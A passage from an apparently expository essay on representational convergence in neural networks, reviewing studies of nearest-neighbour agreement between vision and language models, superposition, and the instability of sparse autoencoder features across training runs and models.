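Koepke and colleagues kept Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to a million Wikipedia pairs and up to 15 million pairs from LAION, a dataset of web images and captions. They used DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an openly available language model. The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when the collection had 1,024 items, but only 0.8% when it had 15 million. The overlap in the single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

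They also tried a neighbourhood that grows with the collection, covering the nearest 1% of items (k = n/100). That is about ten neighbours among 1,024 items and 150,000 among 15 million. Measured this way, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew.

A made-up case shows how both results could arise. Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 categories, such as cars and harbours, but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. With 1,100 items, 11 to a category, each item's ten nearest neighbours are the ten others in its category, so the models agree perfectly. With 1.1 million items, 11,000 to a category, each item's ten nearest neighbours come from the 10,999 others in its category. Because the two arrangements are unrelated, the models share only about 0.0009 of these neighbours. If we count the nearest 11,000 instead of the nearest ten, the models agree almost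 perfectly again. Real models agree less than this example suggests, with a score of only 0.135 for 1,024 items, but the pattern is the same.

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with cars. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car picture may be the only other car, in both models. In a large collection, the two models may have different but reasonable nearest neighbors. The vision model's may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption that names the same make of car.

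A larger collection might make any two networks disagree more, so Koepke and colleagues also enlarged the collection for pairs of language models and pairs of vision models. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Scores for pairs within one modality at most halved over a range in which scores between images and text fell about fiftyfold. The drop between modalities persisted when they chose the layers afresh for each collection size, and when they used other models or new captions of about 500 words.

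These controls also matter for the argument about features. Two language models, or two vision models, can agree in fine detail even when there are a million alternatives. The collapse therefore undermines the claim that images and text lead to the same representation, but not the claim that networks trained on similar material do. However, rival explanations are strongest for agreement within a modality, because two sizes of the same model come from the same developers and largely the same recipe.

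The trend with ability also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models departed from the trend suggested by Huh and colleagues' models, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by the kinds of language test that Huh and colleagues had used. Every vision model in this comparison was a version of DINOv2, so it remains unclear whether agreement would keep growing if language and vision models improved together.

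### What "local" agreement means

Both teams agree that, with about a thousand items, vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance. They disagree about whether this agreement is local. Gröger and colleagues call a measure local if it depends only on which k items are closest to each item, rather than on the distances between all pairs, and they set k between 10 and 100. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and that an item may have little in common with its tenth neighbour beyond a broad category. On their reading, the local and global measures both detected the same coarse overlap and the local one happened to keep its trend, which does not show that local structure survives while global structure fails.

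The figures from the two studies are compatible because Gröger and colleagues never used a collection large enough to test finer agreement. Calibration cannot make up for this, since the chance level is already tiny. Koepke and colleagues calculate that correcting for chance lowers a score by at most about 0.009 with 1,024 items and by much less with larger collections.

Gröger and colleagues found that agreement grew most clearly with ability at k = 10, about 1% of their collection, and that this growth flattened at k = 100, about a tenth. With a million items, Koepke and colleagues found the growth among the nearest 1% but not among the nearest ten. Together, these results suggest a pattern that neither study discusses, in which improving language models approach vision models mainly in neighborhoods smaller than a tenth of all items but larger than the few closest matches.

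A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that 0.008 is still far above chance, since two random sets of ten from 15 million would overlap by less than one part in a million on average. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every neighbourhood size, so an overlap of about 1% indicates partial agreement rather than convergence, even though it is a large multiple of chance. We think this is a sound objection to the claim that the representations are becoming the same. The two kinds of model could still share some real structure and differ on the rest, which is close to what Koepke and colleagues conclude.

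Another reply is that captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so we should not expect vision and language models to agree perfectly. Huh and colleagues made this point and found that longer captions improved the match. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using captions of various lengths. Agreement improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then stalled, well below the level that two vision models reached with each other. Measured by CKA, which is sensitive mainly to the strongest directions, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that level. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two networks' tables of distances between all pairs of inputs, it was only 51% to 58%.

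Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on the order within them, but not all their figures fit. When they computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet category, the language models reached 77% to 85% of the vision models' level, closer than they came on the ordering of all the images together. The language models seem to capture more detail within categories than this interpretation implies, at least when given long captions.

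The dispute is relevant to which features could be shared. If vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories, their agreement might be evidence for a feature such as "car" but not for the finer distinctions that a full decomposition would need.

### Agreement that superposition hides

Chance and the search for the best-matching layers make networks look more alike than they are, while superposition can make them look less alike. Two networks might encode exactly the same features but pack them into their neurons differently, and most similarity scores depend on the packing.

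The effect is easiest to see when we match neurons one to one. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) compare a network in which each neuron represents one feature with another in which each neuron mixes n features equally. If the features are uncorrelated, the best correlation between a neuron in the first network and one in the second is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features. To check that separately trained networks store features differently, they trained pairs of tiny networks from different random starts to store 64 made-up features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair spread their shared features over neurons differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. So the poor matches between neurons that Brown and colleagues found in image classifiers need not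 mean that the classifiers had learned different things.

One might hope that CKA would escape the problem, because it ignores rotations. But different packings are usually not rotations of each other. Suppose two networks each store cat, car and dog in two neurons:

| | cat | car | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| **Network B** | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

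If the three seldom appear together, we can tell from either network's activity which of them is in the picture. But in network A cat and dog are opposites, while in network B cat and car are. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that when the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, CKA over many inputs depends only on the inner products between the feature directions:

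CKA ≈ Σ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ Hᵢⱼ²)

Here G and H are the two networks' tables of inner products between features i and j. Each table has three 1s on the diagonal, two entries of −1, and 0s elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places in the two tables. The numerator is 3, the denominator is √(5 × 5) = 5, and the CKA is 0.6, even though the networks have the same features.

The CKA score falls further as the packing gets tighter. If two networks pack the same n features into m neurons at random, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a CKA of roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 features, that is about 0.33 with 500 neurons and 0.09 with 100. They also found in simulations that two networks sharing only some of their features can score higher than two networks sharing all of them, if the second pair packs its features more tightly. So CKA can't reliably rank pairs of networks by how many features they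 share.

Calibration doesn't fix this, because shuffling the pairs shows what score to expect from unrelated networks, but not how much a difference in packing has lowered the score of related ones. Packing is also another possible reason why larger models look more alike. If they have more room for their features and pack them less tightly, their scores would rise even if the smaller models already shared the same features.

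Liu and colleagues recommend recovering the features first, then comparing them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of directions. Longon and colleagues found that matching SAE entries instead of neurons sharply raised the score for tiny networks of 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for networks of 8, perhaps because those pairs had stored fewer features in common. Longon and colleagues also report that the score rose in the deeper layers of image classifiers trained from different random starts.

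Liu and colleagues tried the idea on DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models. In most of the comparisons, the SAE entries for one model predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained the two models' SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's entries. Entries trained to predict the other model should predict it well, whether or not they are features that both models already had. The SAEs also had twice as many entries as the models had neurons. The experiment shows that a shared list of directions can describe both models, but not that we would arrive at that list by studying each model on its own.

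How superposition affects shared neighbours is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that packing distorts long distances more than it changes which points are near each other. They leave the analysis to future work, but this would help explain why Gröger and colleagues found neighbours better preserved. We also don't know how much of the collapse in the large collections is due to packing. If different packings were the main cause, we might expect agreement between two vision models to collapse too, but Koepke and colleagues found that DINOv2 and CLIP agreed with each other much better than either kind of model did with language models. This doesn't rule out packing as the main cause, because two vision models may have more similar packings than a vision model and a language model do.

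## Testing whether the same individual features recur

The argument from agreement requires the same individual features to appear in different networks, and even perfect agreement between whole spaces doesn't establish that. Some researchers test for recurring features by looking for matching parts in separately trained networks. Others rerun the feature-extraction tool on a single network to see whether it returns the same list. The results of the second test limit what the first can show.

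### Matching neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to compare, and *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared them across four image classifiers. The four had the same design and training photographs, differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached about 59% accuracy. Li and colleagues matched each neuron with the one in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated most with its own. Some neurons in the first layer had almost perfect matches, but 17% had none with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

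Li and colleagues suspected that the copies might divide the same material among different numbers of neurons. If one copy used six neurons for human faces and another used five, both could represent the same range of faces, but at least one neuron would have no counterpart. To test this, they predicted each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted a neuron in the other copy almost as well as all 256 did. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 gave a reasonable prediction. They concluded that the copies share small subspaces (sets of directions that a few neurons cover together) but not the directions of individual neurons within them.

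The evidence for this comes mainly from the first two layers. In deeper layers, even the best predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had failed.

Later searches also found a minority of shared neurons. Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, found units with matching activity in vision models built for different tasks, including classification and image generation. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random starting weights and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same text across models.

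These low figures are weak evidence against shared features, because superposition can hide a match. Suppose two networks encode identical features, but a neuron in one mixes more than four of them equally, while a neuron in the other represents just one of those four or more. By Longon and colleagues' formula, the pair falls below Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. More recent studies therefore mostly compare the entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons.

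### Matching the entries of sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a layer's activity x into a long list of strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds a direction dᵢ for each entry in the list and approximates the activity as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant. The list of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping few entries active, either by penalising the total strength or, in a TopK SAE, by keeping only the k largest strengths. Papers usually call the entries features. Whether they are the network's own features is what we are trying to find out, so the word "entries" is safer.

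Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched entries between pairs of language models, such as two sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The models in each pair divide text into the same tokens (words or pieces of words), so their entries could be compared token by token. For each entry in one SAE, Lan and colleagues found the entry in the other whose strengths correlated most with its own over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They then dropped matched pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several entries had the same partner. Typically 20% of the matched pairs remained (range 10% to 30%), but only 7% did for two Llama models.

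Lan and colleagues then tested whether the surviving entries are related to one another in the same way in both models. They used SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards the weakest directions. In the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same entries at random. Groups of entries with related meanings often matched too. For 24 entries about emotions in the two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For entries about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, it was 0.39 compared with 0.17, a gap that chance could explain.

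The shuffled baseline shows that the surviving pairs have similar geometry, but not how many pairs would have survived by chance. The closest estimate comes from an untrained copy of Pythia, where 1% survived, compared with 2% to 4% for trained networks with SAEs of the same modest quality. The 20% could understate what the models share, because the filters remove entries for punctuation, which the models may well have in common. It could also overstate it, because a sample of 22,500 tokens contains only a few examples of a rare property, and an entry that fires on a single token correlates perfectly with any entry in the other model that fires only on that token.

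Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the models' feature spaces are similar, and they say that SAEs don't consistently capture the same features.

### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can avoid matching entries by training a single dictionary for several networks. Each entry has a separate direction in each network, so entry 500 might have one direction in Llama and another in Gemma. The designs differ in how they compute which entries are active. A crosscoder combines the activity of all the networks into one list of strengths. For each batch of data, a universal SAE computes the strengths from one randomly chosen network and uses them to reconstruct the activity of all the networks.

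Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a dictionary of 32,768 entries for four language models with between one and two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Their training works as follows:

1. All four models read the same text. Because each divides it into tokens differently, an algorithm finds the points at which all four have finished the same stretch of text and records their activity there.
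2. Each model's own encoder turns its activity into 32,768 strengths.
3. The method scales the four lists so that each model counts equally, adds them up, and switches on the 128 entries with the largest totals for all four models at once. Half the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
4. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activity from its own strengths, and also from the strengths of each of the other three.

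The shared dictionary reproduced 80.3% of the variance in the models' activity on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on a single model. When 128 entries were selected for each model independently, about 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The strength of a typical entry had a correlation of 0.79 between models, compared with about 0 by chance. When Ognev and colleagues trained an SAE on each model separately and matched the entries afterwards, the median correlation of the best matches was only 0.45.

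These results are less striking because steps 3 and 4 push the models to agree. In an earlier version of the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing one model's activity from another's strengths. The share of variance in one model's activity explained by another's strengths then fell from 60% to 4%. The median correlation fell less, from 0.87 to 0.70, but the models still shared one selection of entries throughout training.

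Other joint methods also gave very different results for the same four models. SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary, had a median correlation of 0.94 when it selected entries jointly for all the models and zero when it selected them separately for each. A universal SAE also scored zero, though Ognev and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description, so a better-tuned version might do better. Still, if the measured amount of sharing depends this much on the method, we can't treat any one method's result as a fact about the networks.

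There is better evidence that SharedSAE captures something the models have in common. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only each new model's encoder and decoder. When they held out each of the original four models in turn and then attached it, the result had about 98% of the quality of a dedicated SAE. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated laboratory, the figure was 101%. The shared entries also explained 73% of the variance in one model's activity from another's, compared with 61% for a linear map between the raw activities.

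But none of this shows that only one list of entries is possible. Take the two small networks from earlier, the second of which is the first turned by 45 degrees. A joint dictionary could have one entry for cat and one for car, each with one direction per network. Or it could add a third entry for photographs that show both, and describe such a photograph with one active entry instead of two. Either dictionary would reconstruct every photograph exactly, and all its entries would correlate perfectly between the networks. A joint dictionary can therefore find a space that the networks share and still impose its own way of dividing it.

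### Training the same tool twice

If SAEs simply recovered a network's features, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. The usual test changes only the seed, which sets the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test and matched the entries of the two SAEs one to one by direction. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries were common to both runs. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a network's activity, but that we should not take it as the list of features the network truly uses.

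Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each entry reappears in other training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, all on the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time. An entry "reappears" in another run if some entry there points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

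Random directions would almost never fall within that angle by chance. GPT-2's activity has 768 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. But the rule can still match entries that mean different things. In our two-neuron layer, the directions for "cat" and "cat plus car" are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. So if one run learned an entry for cats and another learned an entry for cats together with cars, the rule could count them as the same.

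On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this standard 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable, which leaves 38% in between. These shares depend on the kind of SAE:

| SAE on the same GPT-2 layer | Entries active at a time | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
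|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength learn the most reproducible entries, but they describe the network's activity less accurately. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active entries improves accuracy but reduces stability, perhaps because there are then more ways to describe the same activity.

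More training data reduces the instability but does not eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept growing, but more and more slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that two SAEs can preserve a model's predictions nearly equally well even when few of their dictionary entries match. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. But in one common type of SAE, only 2% of the entries strictly matched the reference's, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

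Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same entries as one trained on all of it as the data grow without limit. One condition is that every best solution to the training problem contains the same entries, though possibly in a different order. This is close to what a defender of the argument from agreement needs to establish, so the theorem can't independently support that argument.

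### No natural size for the dictionary

Researchers who train an SAE also have to choose how many entries it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when this number changes. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that cannot be split any further, and their two experiments address completeness and splitting.

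SAE stitching moves entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activity. Some of these entries improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE was incomplete and had missed information that they carried. Others were very similar to entries that the smaller SAE already had, and could replace them.

The other experiment gives a reason to doubt that training a bigger SAE would help. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE often split an entry into several more general ones. For example, it split an entry for Einstein into something like "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Our small layer suggests why large dictionaries would contain such compounds. Training an SAE to keep few entries active rewards it for describing a photograph of a cat and a car with one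 combined entry instead of two, and a larger dictionary has more room for such entries.

Together, the experiments show that small dictionaries leave out features and large ones contain compounds, and neither experiment identifies a size that avoids both problems. Treating the parts found by the meta-SAE as the real features doesn't solve this, because someone has to choose the meta-SAE's size too. Some compounds, perhaps including "Einstein", may be genuine features because the network uses them as units, but showing this would require evidence about the network's computations, beyond the fact that the entries recur.

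### Unstable entries in reproducible regions

When an entry fails to reappear, the new run may have missed something, or it may have described the same thing with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found support for the second explanation. For each run, they found the subspace that captured most of the spread in the unstable entries' directions. The subspace from one run fitted the unstable entries of other runs well, even though the individual directions differed. The unstable entries were also concentrated in somewhat fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable entries.

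To see how this could arise, they created artificial activity from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in scattered directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds consistently recovered the scattered features almost perfectly. They also found the plane containing the other twenty, but each run divided it differently, and the corresponding entries reappeared across runs only about 25% of the time.

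The twenty features in the plane were real by construction, so a feature can be real and still fail to recur. However, the SAEs' output did not show which division of the plane was correct. Someone with only the SAEs could recover the region but would have no grounds for saying which features it contains.

It is less certain how far this explains the unstable entries in GPT-2. The region there has about 450 dimensions (59% of 768), far more than a plane. A randomly chosen subspace of that size would capture about 59% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable entry arises this way. Still, the pattern resembles what Li and colleagues found for neurons in 2015, when different copies of a network covered the same small subspaces with different neurons.

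### Agreement between seeds as a ceiling

Disagreement between SAE runs on the same network affects how we should interpret disagreement between networks. Suppose, as an invented example, that an SAE has 10,000 entries, of which 5,000 come out the same in every run and 5,000 come out differently. Two runs on network A then agree on 50% of their entries.

Suppose a network B encodes exactly the same features as A, in a rotated space. Training an SAE on B is in effect training another one on A, so after matching we should expect the SAEs from A and B to agree on 50% of the entries too. If we expected 100% agreement between networks with the same features, we would wrongly conclude that half of their features differ.

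Agreement between seeds on one network is therefore the practical ceiling for agreement between networks whose SAEs we train separately. Suppose another network C agrees with A on 23% of entries, and that unrelated networks would agree on 5% by chance. The share of the achievable agreement is then

(observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance) = (23 − 5) / (50 − 5) = 0.40

So the networks share more than the raw 23% suggests. This supports the premise that networks share features, but not the premise that their shared structure singles out one decomposition. Even with B, which is as similar to A as a network can be, half of the entries depend on the seed, and B's agreement with A gives us no reason to prefer one run's version of those entries to another's.

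Ognev and colleagues provide a real comparison of this kind, using the correlation between the strengths of matched entries instead of the share of entries that match:

| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw neurons of different models, best matches | 0.14 |
| Separate SAEs on different models, best matches | 0.45 |
| Two SAEs on the same model from different seeds, best matches | 0.77 |
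| SharedSAE, with each model choosing its entries alone | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, with the models choosing together | 0.90 |

The figure of 0.45, out of a maximum of 1, is about 58% of what two SAEs on the same model achieve. That percentage is rough because it treats chance as zero, although searching thousands of features for the best match would find some correlation even between unrelated models. The same-model figure also comes from one pair of seeds on one model, Qwen3.

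The same table bears on whether a joint dictionary finds common features or imposes them. SharedSAE's entries had a correlation of 0.79 across four different models, slightly higher than the 0.77 between two SAEs trained separately on the same model. Different models can hardly be more alike than a model is to itself, so part of this agreement must come from training the dictionary jointly. Where separate runs would divide a region differently, the joint dictionary makes all four models use one division. The comparison isn't completely clean, since the figure for the separate SAEs rises to 0.87 if we count only entries that are each other's best match. But the correlation of 0.79 cannot be evidence that all of these entries were already in the models.

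The ceiling also varies widely. When Lan and colleagues trained SAEs from two seeds on Pythia-70m, the average SVCCA score between corresponding layers was 0.376, which they attributed partly to the small amount of training data. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAEs from different seeds scored 0.94, and every entry in one had a unique match in the other. So a score between networks means little unless researchers also report the score between SAEs trained from two seeds on a single network, using the same SAE type, amount of data and measure.

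### Whether only the stable entries matter

A defender might reply that we should ignore the unstable entries if the stable ones account for most of the network's activity. A list that covers only part of that activity could still be privileged for that part.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. They switched off either N stable entries or 4N unstable ones, using more of the unstable ones because they are active less often, and put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing the unstable entries made little difference to the accuracy of the reconstruction or to GPT-2's prediction of the next token, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable entries also seem to concern less interesting properties. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable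 entries and 32% of stable ones.

An attempt to build an SAE from stable entries alone further supports the defence. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But some entries became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the less stable directions were useful for reconstruction.

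This evidence seems good enough to reject the extreme view that SAE entries are arbitrary. More than half of GPT-2's entries recurred in nearly every run, far more often than chance allows, and the stable share fell sharply on an untrained GPT-2. But for several reasons, this evidence doesn't give the defender a list of the network's features.

The stable entries make up only about half of the list. Another 38% fall between the two groups, and the masking experiment left them out. A defender of a privileged decomposition would have to decide how reproducible an entry must be to count as a feature, and nothing in the network determines that threshold.

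The experiment also measures the average effect on ordinary text. An entry for an unusual situation, such as the model being tested, could matter a great deal when active but barely change the average. Most unstable entries probably aren't like this, given what they respond to, but those relevant to a system's goals might be rare, and the average would not reveal them.

An entry's usefulness is a poor guide to whether it is real. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference did, though only 2% of entries strictly matched. If very different dictionaries can preserve predictions about equally well, a set of entries can account for most of one dictionary's performance without being the network's own parts.

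Stability also depends on how the SAE is trained. With a penalty on total strength, 81% of the entries were stable, against 52% for a TopK SAE with a similar number active, and Leask and colleagues' results suggest that changing the size of the dictionary would also change the list. Each group of SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared had the same training objective, size and data, so the runs could agree because of this shared setup. In our small example, an SAE with three entries that is trained to keep as few active as possible would learn an entry for "cat and car together" whenever the training photographs made that worthwhile. It would do so from almost any seed, so the entry would be stable whether or not the network treats the combination as a feature.

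## Telling the structure of the world from shared data, architecture and tools

Two SAEs may agree because they share a design and training data, and two networks may agree for the same reasons. If two language models represent harbours similarly, this may be because harbours have a structure that any competent learner would find. But the models may also have learned from the same web pages or use the same kind of layers, and the tool used to compare them may have created some of the similarity. Each possible cause needs its own control, a comparison that removes that cause and, ideally, leaves the others in place.

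| Possible cause of agreement | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Train networks on collections with no items, and preferably no sources, in common |
| Similar objectives | Train networks on the same data for different tasks |
| Similar architecture | Compare different designs, and compare untrained copies, which have a design but have learned nothing |
| Habits of the research community | Compare networks with systems that AI researchers did not design, such as brains |
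| The analysis tool | Apply the tool to untrained networks, or to synthetic data with known features |

If agreement survives all of these controls, structure that any competent learner would find becomes the best explanation.

### How much agreement should change our minds

Suppose we start out undecided between two explanations. On the structure hypothesis, networks agree because of structure that any competent learner would find. On the shared-design hypothesis, they agree because of their common data, architecture and objectives. In practice both may contribute, but treating them as rivals keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that we would expect two large language models to agree with probability 0.9 if the structure hypothesis were true, and 0.8 if the shared-design hypothesis were. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) If we then find that the models agree, Bayes' rule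 gives

P(structure | agreement) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

We learn almost nothing when two networks with similar data, architectures and objectives agree, because we expected agreement whether it comes from the structure of the world or from shared design. Suppose we instead compare two networks that differ in all three. We might still expect agreement with probability 0.8 on the structure hypothesis, but only 0.2 on the shared-design hypothesis. If these networks agree, the probability of the structure hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

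Comparing more pairs of similar models doesn't make up for the lack of a control. If common data and design made one pair agree, they would probably make the others agree too, so we learn little from the rest once we have seen the first. Ten pairs would raise the probability to about 0.76 if each gave independent evidence, so the actual increase is smaller.

### The three pressures toward convergence

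Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why networks should converge. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that every task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a network that must do many things. The capacity hypothesis is that if some representation is best for a given objective, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that networks favour simple ways of fitting their data, and larger networks do so more strongly.

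Training on many tasks gives the best reason to look for an explanation of convergence beyond shared design, because the tasks constrain the network from outside. But developers choose those tasks and the data. A network trained on a thousand tasks based on one collection of web text has to fit that text, which means fitting the world only if the text is a good enough sample of it. Huh and colleagues expect that with enough data it will be.

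Capacity explains why large networks would reach the same optimum, but the objective and the data determine where that optimum lies. Huh and colleagues claim this convergence only for networks with the same objective, or with different objectives that have similar solutions. All of this is compatible with the shared-design hypothesis.

It is harder to tell whether a shared bias toward simplicity reflects the structure of the world or the way networks are built and trained. Some of the bias comes from techniques that engineers add deliberately, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and some seems to be built into deep networks. In either case, what counts as simple depends on the learner, and a learner with a different standard might settle on a different representation. Huh and colleagues point out that the fundamental laws of nature may be simple too, but that would connect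 the bias to the structure of the world only if those laws were simple by the networks' standard.

Huh and colleagues also describe pressures toward convergence that don't come from the structure of the world. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as humans do, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A design may also succeed because it suits the available chips (the "hardware lottery"). Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems trained to do many things well, since a system might do one narrow job well by relying on shortcuts.

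### Shared data and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small image classifiers, image generators and language models on datasets that overlapped by a chosen fraction, from none to all. As the overlap grew, the two models' representations became more similar as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), with a few exceptions among the image generators. The chance effect of width that inflates CKA can't explain this trend, because each pair of models had the same architecture at every level of overlap.

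One experiment separated tasks from data by using 800,000 pictures that could be labelled by shape, digit or colour. Both networks in each pair trained on the same pictures, but their tasks overlapped to different degrees. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. Other pairs had one attribute in common, and in the last pair both networks learned all three. CKA rose with the overlap in tasks. The networks' representations therefore depended on what each network had to do as well as on the structure in the pictures.

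Li, Vu and colleagues also measured how closely overlap and similarity were related, using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. It was 0.36 for data overlap, 0.57 for task overlap and 0.75 when both increased together. This ranking is rough because the task figure comes from a different set of pictures and a single type of network. They make no claim about the size of these effects in today's largest models, but they note that the developers of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, so the question is relevant to those models too.

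Two networks might agree because of something their training sets share, even if the sets have no items in common. Li, Vu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on such sets, of face photographs for example, had similar representations. This might be because faces have a definite structure, or because people photograph faces in standard ways.

A stricter control is to train two models on text in different languages, so that they share no sentences. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2018 case in which researchers used a rotation to align word representations from different languages. Shared documents are unlikely to fully explain this alignment. But speakers of different languages have similar bodies, needs and surroundings, so the common structure may reflect human life rather than features of the world that any learner would find.

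Other controls have found lasting differences between competent networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that training objectives are crucial to whether two models with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on another. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks with different training histories learned to classify handwritten digits about equally accurately, but their representations still differed after 50,000 training updates. The paper claims only that such differences can persist, because it tested one compact type of network on one simple dataset, and longer training might still remove them.

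### Shared architecture

Architecture is harder to isolate because networks with different designs usually differ in other ways too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared four small and medium-sized language models. Alibaba's Qwen2, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Mistral AI's Mistral are decoder-only models, which process each word using only the words before it. For the fourth model, Google's FLAN-T5, the paper studied the encoder, which uses the words on both sides.

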